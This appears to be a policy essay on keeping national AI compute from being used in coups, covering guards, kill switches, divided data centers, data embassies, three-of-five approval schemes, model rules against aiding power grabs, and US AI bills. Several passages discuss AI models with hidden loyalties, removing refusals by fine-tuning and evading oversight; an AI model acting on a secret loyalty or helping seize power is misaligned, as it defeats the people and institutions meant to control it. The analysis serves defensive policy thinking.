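| Copies kept abroad | Gold and currency reserves in foreign banks | Plotters seize every site in the country |

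Several governments have made arrangements that resemble some of these, but none describes them as a defense against coups. They cite economic growth, military strength and independence from other countries, which could plausibly explain the arrangements without any hidden motive.

### Guards and military bases

To keep 100 guards on duty at a data center around the clock in eight-hour shifts, a ruler needs 300 soldiers, and perhaps 400 after allowing for leave, illness and training. At 400 each, five sites would need 2,000. The parallel forces that Quinlivan studied worked because they stood between the army and the capital, but many data centers are far from any city, so their guards could be hours away when rebels reached the palace. A ruler with few reliable troops might do better to spend money on spare computing capacity than on guards.

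The guards could also become a threat. They could switch the site off as easily as rebels could, which would give their commander leverage. General Tchiani overthrew Niger's president while in charge of protecting him. Guards on site also can't stop an administrator who logs in remotely.

Putting the data center on an existing military base would save on guards. The United States is doing this on a large scale, though for other reasons. In March 2026 the Army conditionally chose two companies to build data centers on its land, the investment firm Carlyle at Fort Bliss in Texas and CyrusOne at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026) quotes the Army secretary, Dan Driscoll, who called AI "a force multiplier" that keeps the Army ahead of its adversaries. The companies will pay for the buildings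 under 50-year leases, according to Bloomberg Government's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reported that, in return, the Army gets a share of each site's computing power for its weapons and decision-making systems.

The Army offered land on nine more bases in November. The Air Force has made a similar offer, and the Energy Department is leasing out old nuclear sites. One of its projects is a $100 billion campus that the investment firm Brookfield will run at a former uranium plant in Paducah, Kentucky. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) gives practical reasons for choosing Paducah, which already has power lines, water, fiber connections and empty land. The department also wants to create jobs and win what it calls "the AI race".

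Soldiers may not control a data center on their own base. Under this kind of lease, the Army "acts purely as a landlord" and the tenant pays to operate and secure the facility, according to the U.S. Army's *Army announces conditional lease awards for domestic critical mineral processing facilities* (2026). That announcement concerned mineral plants, but it lists the Fort Bliss and Dugway projects as uses of the same model. The company's own guards would therefore secure the building, inside the Army's fence.

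An ordinary military base would be a poor site for national compute if the ruler feared his army. Soldiers carry out most coups, and those who live on the base are already inside the fence. Niger's rebels began their August 2026 coup attempt at an air base. The American rules on electricity would add to the danger. *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026) reports that the sites on the nine bases must be able to restore power within an hour of a grid failure and keep it on for at least 14 days. This is sensible preparation for a war or a storm, but if plotters held the base, the government could no longer shut the site down by telling the utility to cut the power.

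### Relatives and loyalists at the operator

In the Gulf, members of the ruling families already chair the main state-backed AI companies. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and a brother of the country's president, chairs G42, an AI and cloud computing company in Abu Dhabi. Microsoft owns a minority stake, and its president, Brad Smith, sits on the board, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting*. Tahnoon also chairs MGX, an investment company that co-led a $122 billion funding round for OpenAI, as Sharjah 24's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s second board meeting of 2026* (2026) reported. He also heads Abu Dhabi's official AI council, and the emirate's crown prince is his deputy, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI and Advanced Technology Council Reconstituted*.

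Saudi Arabia's crown prince and prime minister, Mohammed bin Salman, chairs HUMAIN, which plans to build six gigawatts of AI data centers in the kingdom by 2034. He also chairs the Public Investment Fund, the sovereign wealth fund that launched HUMAIN in May 2025. The fund controls the company together with Aramco, the state oil company, according to *Saudi AI firm HUMAIN to launch giant global VC fund this year* (Martin, 2026).

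Both countries give mainly economic reasons. PIF (2025), the Saudi fund, said it wanted to diversify the economy and make the kingdom a globally competitive center for AI. G42's board spoke of an "AI-driven economy" and closer technological ties with the United States. HUMAIN's chief executive, Tareq Amin, told Martin that the company is spreading its data centers across the country and hardening them, using what Aramco learned from protecting oil installations. But he was describing HUMAIN's response to the war with Iran, and the measures are meant to protect against drones and missiles.

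These appointments resemble the older practice of giving sensitive posts to relatives, which Quinlivan described in Saudi Arabia. The resemblance is only weak evidence that the appointments are meant to prevent coups, because the same men run much else besides AI. Tahnoon's portfolio includes a sovereign wealth fund and a large bank, according to Outlook India's *Who Is Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed?*. If the ruling families chair most of the important state companies, we would expect them to chair the AI ones anyway.

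A loyal chairman could dismiss an executive he suspected of plotting. He would have more trouble with the engineers, because he probably couldn't do their jobs or tell what they were doing. A ruler who also wanted loyal engineers would face the shortage that Quinlivan found in Syria. In a country of 20 million citizens, for example, a ruling family that made up 0.2 percent of them would have 40,000 members. If one person in 2,000 can run a large AI data center, the family would have about 20 such people, far fewer than a big operator needs, and some of them would prefer other work.

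The ruler could vet outsiders instead, but vetting takes time, and delay is expensive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that opening a year late would cost a 100-megawatt American data center about $550 million over its lifetime, more than if its electricity price doubled. The figure would differ in other countries, but it gives an idea of what a ruler might pay to insist on contractors he trusts.

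A ruler who put a relative in charge of computing power to guard against a coup would take the same risk Hafez al-Assad took with his brother Rifaat, namely that the relative might come to see himself as a successor. The relative could then cut off the AI that the ruler's other forces relied on, and his subordinates could not easily refuse.

### Keys and switches in the ruler's hands

A ruler who trusts nobody at the data center's operator could keep the highest level of administrator access himself. Engineers would do the daily work through accounts with fewer permissions, and any major change, such as loading a new model into the army's command system, would need his approval. This would prevent a disloyal minister from making such a change in his name. But the ruler probably wouldn't understand the technical requests he was approving, so an engineer could trick him into authorizing something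 harmful.

A ruler who holds the only key might also be asleep, ill or under arrest when someone urgently needs access. Suppose each keyholder has a 20 percent chance of being out of reach at that moment. If the ruler gives full copies of the key to three aides, the chance that nobody can act falls from 20 percent to 0.16 percent (0.2⁴). But if each aide has a 5 percent chance of joining the plot, there is a 14 percent chance that the plotters have a key. The 0.16 percent figure is also too low for a coup, because plotters would try to arrest all four people on the same night.

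A remote cut-off would let the ruler shut down a site after plotters had captured it. Operators and suppliers can already do this, and the ruler would demand the same power. The Saudi air force's fuel limits are a rough counterpart, but they work without anyone having to react, while a cut-off works only if the ruler learns of the attack and gets a command through to the site.

Plotters could block a remote shutdown command by cutting the data center's network links. The ruler could instead have the servers stop unless they received new permission every few hours. With a six-hour interval, plotters who cut the links would have at most six hours to use the AI. But if a digger cut the fiber by accident, the site would also shut down within six hours, possibly when the government needed it. A shorter interval would give plotters less time but cause more accidental shutdowns.

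A bigger danger is that the ruler's switch would itself become a target. Instead of occupying several data centers to deprive the government of AI, plotters could capture the ruler, or the aide who carried the switch, and force him to use it. Plotters usually try to capture the ruler first anyway, so they might not need to send troops to the data centers at all. A ruler planning an executive coup could also use the switch to cut off the AI and cloud services that his parliament or courts relied on.

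### What would it cost to divide the compute?

Saddam Hussein kept several intelligence agencies with overlapping jobs so that none could plot unnoticed. A ruler could do the same with computing power by giving the army, the interior ministry, the intelligence service and his own office separate data centers, each with its own administrators and models. Plotters in one agency would then control only a quarter of the state's AI, and the other three could use their own systems to look for the plotters.

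The separation would hamper training most. Suppose a training run needs 100,000 chips for 30 days, or three million chip-days. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that OpenAI's campus in Abilene was running about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips by December 2025. If four agencies each have a separate block of 25,000 chips, one agency needs 3,000,000 / 25,000 = 120 days for the same run. It might finish slightly sooner, because chips in smaller groups spend less time waiting for one another.

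The four blocks together have as much computing capacity as the undivided site, so either arrangement could train four models in 120 days. But the undivided site could train them one after another and finish one every 30 days, while the agencies would all wait until day 120. It could also spend the whole 120 days on one model with four times as much training, which none of the agencies could match in that time. And if the agencies distrust each other, they may train four nearly identical models and waste most of the effort.

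Very fast links between the blocks would let the agencies train one model together. They would then have to share results constantly, and a disloyal administrator in one agency might sabotage the model for all four. The ruler would lose much of the protection he wanted from dividing the compute.

Dividing the chips does much less harm to inference, because each copy of a finished model runs separately on a few servers. If a copy needs eight chips, 100,000 chips can run 12,500 copies, whether they are in one block or four. Division causes a loss when one agency needs more chips than its block holds. Suppose each of the four agencies normally needs 15,000 chips, and the interior ministry suddenly needs 30,000 because soldiers are moving in the capital. An undivided site could supply the total of 75,000. With separate blocks, the ministry has only 25,000 and must leave a sixth of its work undone,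 while 30,000 chips sit idle at the other agencies.

Most governments could divide their compute among agencies fairly cheaply, because they run models that somebody else trained. The bigger drawback may be political. In 1990, Iraq's chief of staff didn't know that the Republican Guard had invaded Kuwait, and agencies that feared each other would have the same reasons to withhold what they learned from their AI. An agency with its own AI could also use it to plan a coup.

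### China's national computing network

China, by contrast, is trying to join its data centers into one national network. Gao Wen, director of Peng Cheng Laboratory, described three stages in China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026). The first is a single database of the country's computing resources, updated in real time, which already covers about 70 percent of them. In the second, over the next five years, the network will start to coordinate tasks within companies or between cooperating firms. In the last, work would move freely among many providers, which Gao thinks could take one or two decades.

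China is coordinating its data centers nationally mainly for efficiency and self-reliance. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of expert comments, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes that American export controls have pushed China to get more out of the chips it has. Local governments had built data centers to meet official targets, often without enough demand or electricity, and the plan gives the central authorities more say over where new ones go. Officially, the state does not intend to run everything. In *China to accelerate construction of computing power network* (Zhang, 2026), a spokesperson for the planning agency says that market forces will play "a decisive role" and that the agency will coordinate and give guidance.

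If a network like this reached the last stage, the leadership could move urgent work away from a captured site within minutes, and plotters would gain little from taking any one building. But the software that assigned the work would become the most important thing to control, and a few administrators might be able to cut off the army's computing power remotely. That is a distant prospect for now, because a database that lists computers doesn't give anyone control over them.

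### Copies abroad and data embassies

Rulers could keep important data on servers in another country, where plotters can't send soldiers. When the servers are under the state's own legal protection, this is called a data embassy. Estonia set up the first one in Luxembourg under an agreement signed in 2017, a decade after cyberattacks knocked out its banks, newspapers and government websites. Monaco followed in 2021, according to *Data embassies* (Nighat, 2026).

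International law on diplomatic missions doesn't cover a data embassy's rented server room, so Estonia and Luxembourg had to write the protection into a treaty of their own. The Tony Blair Institute's *Digital Embassies and AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes arrangements in which the host promises not to interfere and to keep the site accessible, while the home state controls the encryption keys and decides who may log in. Gartner (2026), a consultancy, says only a few countries have formal data embassies, but it predicts that at least 15 percent of countries in volatile regions will have agreements for them by 2029.

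Governments protecting their digital services have mostly had invasion and cyberattacks in mind. Before and during the Russian invasion of 2022, Ukraine tried to anticipate physical seizure of its digital services, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *The need for a digital safe haven for Ukraine* (2022). Ukraine moved much of its data abroad, but the Tony Blair Institute notes that the country relied heavily on emergency help from technology companies because it had no arrangement ready.

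How well a data embassy would protect a government's AI from plotters depends on what it holds. A stored copy of the weights and records is cheap and would let the government rebuild its systems after defeating a coup, but it would not help during the coup. To keep its AI working then, the government would need a copy that was already running or could start within minutes, with recent data and enough chips set aside. If its urgent work takes 15 of its normal 60 units of capacity, it would have to pay for 15 units abroad that it hardly ever used.

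The Tony Blair Institute calls this more ambitious version a "digital embassy". It can run live systems and may include AI, but the Institute says it is much less tested than simple backup. The Institute also notes that distance slows down time-sensitive work. The delay would hardly affect an official who wanted a summary of police reports, but it might affect a drone. Soldiers could also cut the country's international cables, much as soldiers in Myanmar cut wires inside telecom data centers. That could leave no one in the country able to reach the foreign copy, unless loyal forces had satellite links.

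Legal preparation matters as much as equipment. After Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centers in March 2026, an insurance platform in the Emirates wanted to move its work out of the region temporarily, but it first needed permission from regulators because the law required its data to stay in the country. Jabbour's *When data centres become targets* proposes rules that would allow such moves in an emergency. A government that needed a regulator's permission during a coup might be unable to get it because soldiers had occupied the regulator's office.

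The Tony Blair Institute advises governments to decide in advance who may switch services over to the foreign site. This is harder to decide for a coup than for an earthquake. If only the president can order the switch, plotters can block it by capturing him. If any minister can, a minister who belongs to the plot can take control of the foreign copy. The treaty protects the state's data, but the plotters will be claiming to be the state, so the host would have to decide whom to believe.

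Nighat's main objection is that this dependence undermines the whole idea. A data embassy is only as reliable as the treaty, the host's stability and the goodwill of the companies that run the equipment. Even Estonia's depended on Microsoft, Dell EMC and other private firms. An article in Bloomberg Law warns that sanctions or export controls could also restrict what a data embassy may hold or receive. A host might apply quieter pressure during a trade dispute, such as the regulatory delays and compliance checks mentioned by the Tony Blair Institute.

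Hosting compute abroad would make a ruler dependent on the host government, but a ruler who fears his own army might accept that. He would trade the immediate risk that soldiers seize the site for the risk that a foreign government turns against him later. Keeping reserves in foreign banks involves the same trade. After the 2023 coup in Niger, the West African bloc ECOWAS froze the country's assets in the region's central banks. This hurt the plotters because the neighboring governments supported the ousted president. If those governments had preferred the plotters, the plotters would have had access to the money. A ruler could reduce the danger by using hosts in two countries with different allies, at roughly twice the price.

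### If AI replaced the guards and officials

All these measures assume that people still do most of the guarding and governing. If AI took over that work, as in Forethought's scenarios, a ruler might hope to do without relatives in command, rival services and presidential guards. AI guards wouldn't resent another unit's pay. They also wouldn't switch sides because a general announced on the radio that he had won, unless their makers had built them to.

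No ruler is close to this yet. G42 plans to extend AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, to government services and other sectors, but using agents for administrative work such as processing permits doesn't protect a ruler from a coup.

AI guards would also lack a motive that makes human guards useful. De Bruin found that members of a parallel force often resist a coup because they expect the new rulers to disband them. A machine with no such interest would obey whoever could give it valid orders. A rebel who takes over the right administrator account may therefore not have to persuade the guards, as he would after capturing the commander of a human force.

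The people who maintain the AI would then matter as much as guard commanders do now. They install updates, replace broken parts and decide who can log in, so a plot among them could need only a few people. If each conspirator has a 5 percent chance of giving the plot away, a plot of five engineers has a 77 percent chance of staying secret, compared with 13 percent for a plot of 40 soldiers.

A ruler would probably apply the old methods to the engineers. He could hire people he trusted, have rival teams check each other's updates, and move staff around so that nobody worked on one system for long. He might also want two AI forces that could resist each other, but these would be useful only if they were independent. If two human forces each have an independent 20 percent chance of turning against him, there is a 4 percent chance that both will. If both AI forces run the same model, and there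 is a 20 percent chance that it has a hidden loyalty to someone else, there is a 20 percent chance that both will turn. He would need different models, from different developers, with different people maintaining them. Few companies make the most capable models, and most countries would have to buy both from abroad.

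## Can compute be protected from both plotters and rulers?

Most measures that would keep a country's compute away from plotters also give the ruler more control over it. If only the president can approve changes to the army's AI, a disloyal general can't misuse it, but the president can turn it against a parliament that wants to remove him. Loyal guards and cut-off switches have the same drawback, because the ruler can use them for any purpose. To protect compute from both dangers, a country would have to ensure that nobody acting alone, not even its lawful ruler, could use it to seize power.

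### Dividing suppliers, command and oversight

Forethought's paper on AI-enabled coups has the most detailed plan for protecting against both plotters and rulers. The plan, written for democracies, recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's AI can't compromise the whole army. The suppliers' designs also have to be independent, because if four robot makers all used the same company's AI, that company could compromise all four.

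If, as Davidson thinks, 10 percent of an automated army could be enough for a coup, it would be hard to divide the army among enough suppliers that none could stage one alone. Four equal suppliers would each provide 25 percent, and it would take 11 to bring each below 10 percent, but few companies could make such systems. Having four suppliers would therefore help mainly if the loyal three-quarters of the army fought the disloyal quarter, and someone would have to be free to give that order.

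Forethought suggests two ways to divide command of autonomous weapons. Junior officers could each control a small group of them, so that a general could use a large force only through human subordinates, who might refuse. Alternatively, a large group of weapons could act together, but only on orders that several people had approved. Bigger changes of objective could require more approvals. A court might also be able to veto unlawful orders if it reviewed major decisions, such as sending drones into the capital, since it could hardly review each drone's movements.

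A more speculative proposal would bar fully autonomous weapons from firing on the country's own citizens at home, so that only human soldiers could respond to a human uprising. Neither side in a coup could then use the weapons, but a government that had replaced most of its soldiers with robots would have little left to defend itself with.

Legislatures and courts can't check what they don't know about. Forethought wants AI developers to tell legislators from all major parties what their models can do and how they are using their compute. Legislators should also have access to AI that is good at political strategy, so that the president isn't the only one getting its advice.

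The paper advises against merging a country's leading AI developers into a single national project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks. Outsiders would struggle to check the project's models for hidden loyalties, because they would not understand the latest methods as well and would have no rival AI of similar ability to monitor the models. The paper concedes that a single project could ease the race between companies and better protect model weights from foreign spies. If a government went ahead anyway, the paper recommends that legislative committees, courts and ideally allied countries oversee the project, and that several organizations sell access to its models.

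### Would a ruler just remove the checks?

Forethought accepts that a leader determined to seize power could remove many of these safeguards, but it also argues that a safeguard is harder to remove if it imposes little burden. If a security check takes engineers a few minutes a week, a president who wants to abolish it can't plausibly say that it slows them down.

The paper also argues that nobody yet knows who will be in a position to seize power, so even powerful people have an interest in rules that bind everyone. This is a good reason to adopt the rules early, because the argument will persuade fewer people later. A president who already controls the most capable AI knows that the rules would mainly restrict him.

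Checks can be useful even if a ruler eventually removes them, because removing them takes time and may alert his opponents. A judge took a week to block DOGE's access to the Treasury systems. A court acting at that speed could interrupt an executive coup that took months to prepare, but not one that succeeded overnight.

### Three approvals out of five

Suppose a country's military AI accepts a new kind of mission only if three of five independent officials approve it. The five might be the defense minister, the chief of staff, the speaker of parliament, the leader of the opposition and a senior judge. Plotters who control only two of them can't get such a mission approved. But if three officials refuse, the government can't either, even if rebels are already advancing on the capital.

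The number of approvals determines which of these dangers is greater. Suppose each official has a 10 percent chance of joining a plot, and a 20 percent chance of refusing or being out of reach in a real emergency. If these chances are independent, the results are:

| Approvals needed | Chance that plotters have enough officials | Chance that the government is blocked in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
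| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 26% |

Requiring a fourth approval would make misuse very unlikely but would block the government in about a quarter of emergencies. A country could set different thresholds for different uses, such as two approvals for searching police reports and four for using armed drones in a city.

The chances would not be independent on the night of a coup, as with a ruler's aides who hold copies of a key, because plotters could arrest three of the five officials and might force them to approve a mission. Having the officials work in different places, with some always outside the capital, would help.

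A president could defeat the rule without arresting anyone if he could replace the officials, so only the officials he can't replace protect against him. If he appoints the defense minister and the chief of staff, he effectively has two of the three approvals. If he can also dismiss the judge and name a successor the same afternoon, he has all three.

Engineers can build a three-of-five rule into an encryption key, using a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. In a simplified version, the key is the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each of the five officials receives a different point elsewhere on the curve. Any three points determine the parabola, so three officials can work out the key. Two officials learn nothing about it, because parabolas through their two points can cross the axis at any height.

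Once three officials have combined their points, though, the complete key exists on some computer, and whoever runs that computer could copy it. The AI's software could instead check for three separate approvals each time. But an administrator who could rewrite the software could remove the check, so changes to the software would need three approvals too.

Switching the AI off raises a similar problem. If any one of the five can do it, a single plotter can deprive the government of its defenses, but if three must agree, a hijacked system keeps running until they do. Forethought recommends that autonomous weapons have a remote off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgment, but a country would still have to decide how many people must agree to use it.

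### AI that refuses to help

Soldiers can refuse to take part in a coup, and Forethought wants AI systems to refuse as well. Developers would write this into a model specification, a document that describes how a model should behave, and train the model to follow it. The model would have to obey the law and refuse to help anyone get around a developer's security or give another model a secret loyalty. As of April 2025, Forethought believed existing rules had not been designed with coups in mind.

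Anthropic has since written a rule that clearly covers them. The constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, forbids Claude to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. Claude should refuse to help with illegitimate concentrations of power even if Anthropic asks. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether people are gaining it through a fair process, whether courts, elections and the press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly.

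The late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec rules out using the company's models for mass surveillance or for eroding participation in civic processes. Both could be part of an executive coup.

These documents don't determine what an army's AI would do. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-purpose models, and the company says some of its specialized models don't fully fit it. An army could ask for a model with different rules. Forethought recommends that developers show the full rules for military systems to several outside parties and publish a redacted version.

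Even a model with a good rule has to recognize a coup before it can apply the rule. An officer might ask it for the fastest route from a barracks to the capital, then for a list of units on leave next weekend, then for a draft speech about restoring order. Each request is routine in an army. If he makes them in separate conversations, or has three colleagues make them, the model may never detect the pattern.

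Forethought therefore recommends that developers keep records of how people use the AI and compare them with each user's duties. A review a week later would come too late to stop a coup that was over in a day, but it might catch one that took months to plan. The paper also suggests that AI systems alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup. False alarms would be a serious problem, because officers who plan defenses against coups ask many of the same questions as plotters.

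### Whom should it obey when two groups claim to govern?

A rule requiring AI to obey the lawful government is least useful when people disagree about who the lawful government is. Suppose a general announces that the president has resigned, while the president says in a video that he has not. Each orders the army's AI to ground the other side's helicopters. The model can't settle the question by checking passwords, since the plotters may have taken them from a minister they arrested.

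An executive coup can be harder to judge because the order really comes from the president. When Yoon declared martial law in South Korea, he was the lawful head of state. The constitution required him to lift it if a majority of parliament demanded it, so the law was fairly clear after lawmakers voted. Before the vote, while troops were already on their way to parliament, an AI system would have had to decide for itself whether the declaration was legal.

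Forethought considers three ways for AI to interpret unclear rules and finds a danger in each:

- It could follow what the authors of the rules intended. This would give them too much power, because they might have intentions that nobody else could find in the text.
- It could follow a committee or court. If a supreme court baselessly claimed the powers of the president and parliament, soldiers would probably ignore it, but AI trained to defer to the court would help it take over.
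- It could rely on its own reading of the text. A clever plotter might then find a loophole that no one had anticipated.

The paper doesn't choose one of these options. It recommends testing models and their rules on enormous numbers of strange and controversial cases before anyone relies on them.

Rules about particular acts might be easier to apply than rules about who governs. A model that refused to help anyone stop a parliament from meeting would not have needed to decide whether Yoon's declaration of martial law was legal. But such rules can't cover every case, because a government defending itself may have to arrest officers and even ministers, and a model could have trouble distinguishing those arrests from ones made by plotters.

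The model could also refuse all new military tasks until the dispute ended, while continuing routine work such as air traffic control. But refusing would hurt whichever side relied on the AI more, as would a cloud company's decision to suspend service to everyone. A country could reduce this risk by using the three-of-five rule to authorize some defensive missions before any dispute began over who was in charge.

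### What if the new holders retrain the model?

Anyone who can change a model's weights may be able to remove its refusals. Fine-tuning, a short round of further training, takes far less compute than training the original model. Forethought notes that any fine-tuning could produce a model that breaks its original rules, and that AI companies' technical staff fine-tune models all the time. It would be hard to stop them without stopping much of their research.

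How long a refusal lasts therefore depends on who holds the model. Soldiers who had just occupied a data center probably couldn't retrain the model before the coup was over, but an established ruler could hire people to do it. A company executive, or a president with a cooperative developer, might already have an unrestricted version. Any of them could also switch to a model that anyone can download, if one was good enough.

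Forethought suggests requiring several people's permission to use models without safeguards, or not training such models at all. It also suggests that developers compute a fingerprint of each finished model, a short code calculated from all its weights, and store copies of the code in several safe places. Changing even one weight would change the code, so inspectors could tell that someone had altered the model. They would still have to decide whether the change was a routine update or sabotage.

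A stricter version could prevent altered models from running. The army's servers would load only models whose fingerprints were on an approved list, and three of five officials would have to approve each addition. This could stop a disloyal engineer from replacing the model overnight. It would not stop a ruler who had new servers built without the check, although that would take time and involve many people.

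### The bills before Congress

American lawmakers are considering several bills that would give the government more control over advanced AI. None is law, and their sponsors are mainly worried about dangerous models rather than coups. But officials who can block a model can also decide who gets to use it, so it matters who would hold that power and who could overrule them.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones.

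| Bill | Who would test models | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards, block releases and limit how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Withhold the approval that a model needs before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |

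**The SAFE AI Act** is a discussion draft that two Democrats and a Republican released on 2 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally and before release. That could help against plotters at an AI company, who might otherwise use a secretly disloyal model to build its successors before any outsider had examined it. The regulator could also require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which could in practice prevent them from fully automating their research. Employees still doing real work could notice a plot and refuse to take part.

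The same provisions would strengthen the executive branch. Its evaluators would see the most advanced models before the public or Congress did. The Commerce Secretary, whom the president can dismiss, could block a release. A president might use that power to punish a company that refused to help him. Evaluators who also reported to members of both parties in Congress would be a better check on the president.

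The bill's timetable makes this worse. According to Hashim and colleagues, the secretary could begin issuing emergency orders to halt models almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, promises "strong government oversight and due process" and describes the emergency power as targeted. How well these safeguards would restrain a president depends on how quickly a company could get a judge to review an order, and whether the model would stay off in the meantime.

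The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service, would concentrate power most clearly. Under a licensing system, officials can keep a model off the market by not deciding, whereas a regulator who can only block models must issue an order the company can challenge. Independent testers would make it harder for the government to invent a safety problem, but they could not release the model themselves. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. That could still be an improvement if it replaced unpublished rules with rules a court could enforce.

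**The FRONTIER Act** would leave the most power with companies and outside testers, since it sets no binding federal safety standards. This would give a president fewer ways to pressure a developer, but it would also give an executive more freedom to build a secretly loyal model. The July version applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), and to developers operating in interstate or foreign commerce. Those criteria fit a company much better than an army retraining its own copy of a model.

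None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so states would keep some power. Earlier proposals would have left them less. Policy Gradients reported that the original FRONTIER Act would override new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for the most advanced models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a Senate draft that also combined a federal power to block models with limits on state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called FRONTIER's predecessor the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its sweeping override of state laws made it harmful overall. State laws could make it harder for a company's leaders to misuse AI, but a governor can do little to stop a president from misusing the army's AI systems.

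Another bill shows that involving several officials in a decision may not check the president. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most advanced AI systems to be able to slow them down or shut them off. The Homeland Security Department could order emergency action after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Neither official could veto the order, and the president can dismiss both of them and the Homeland Security secretary. The bill would help if rebels or a company's executives had taken control of an AI system, but it would hardly restrain the president.

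To guard against an executive coup, Congress would also have to limit the government's own use of AI. In June, Schiff proposed a step in that direction, the Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act. UPI's *Sen. Schiff introduces bill to restrict Defense Department's use of AI* reports that the bill would restrict the Defense Department's use of AI in lethal strikes and set rules for autonomous weapons and surveillance systems. A president could break such a law, but it would give soldiers and engineers a clear legal reason to refuse his orders.
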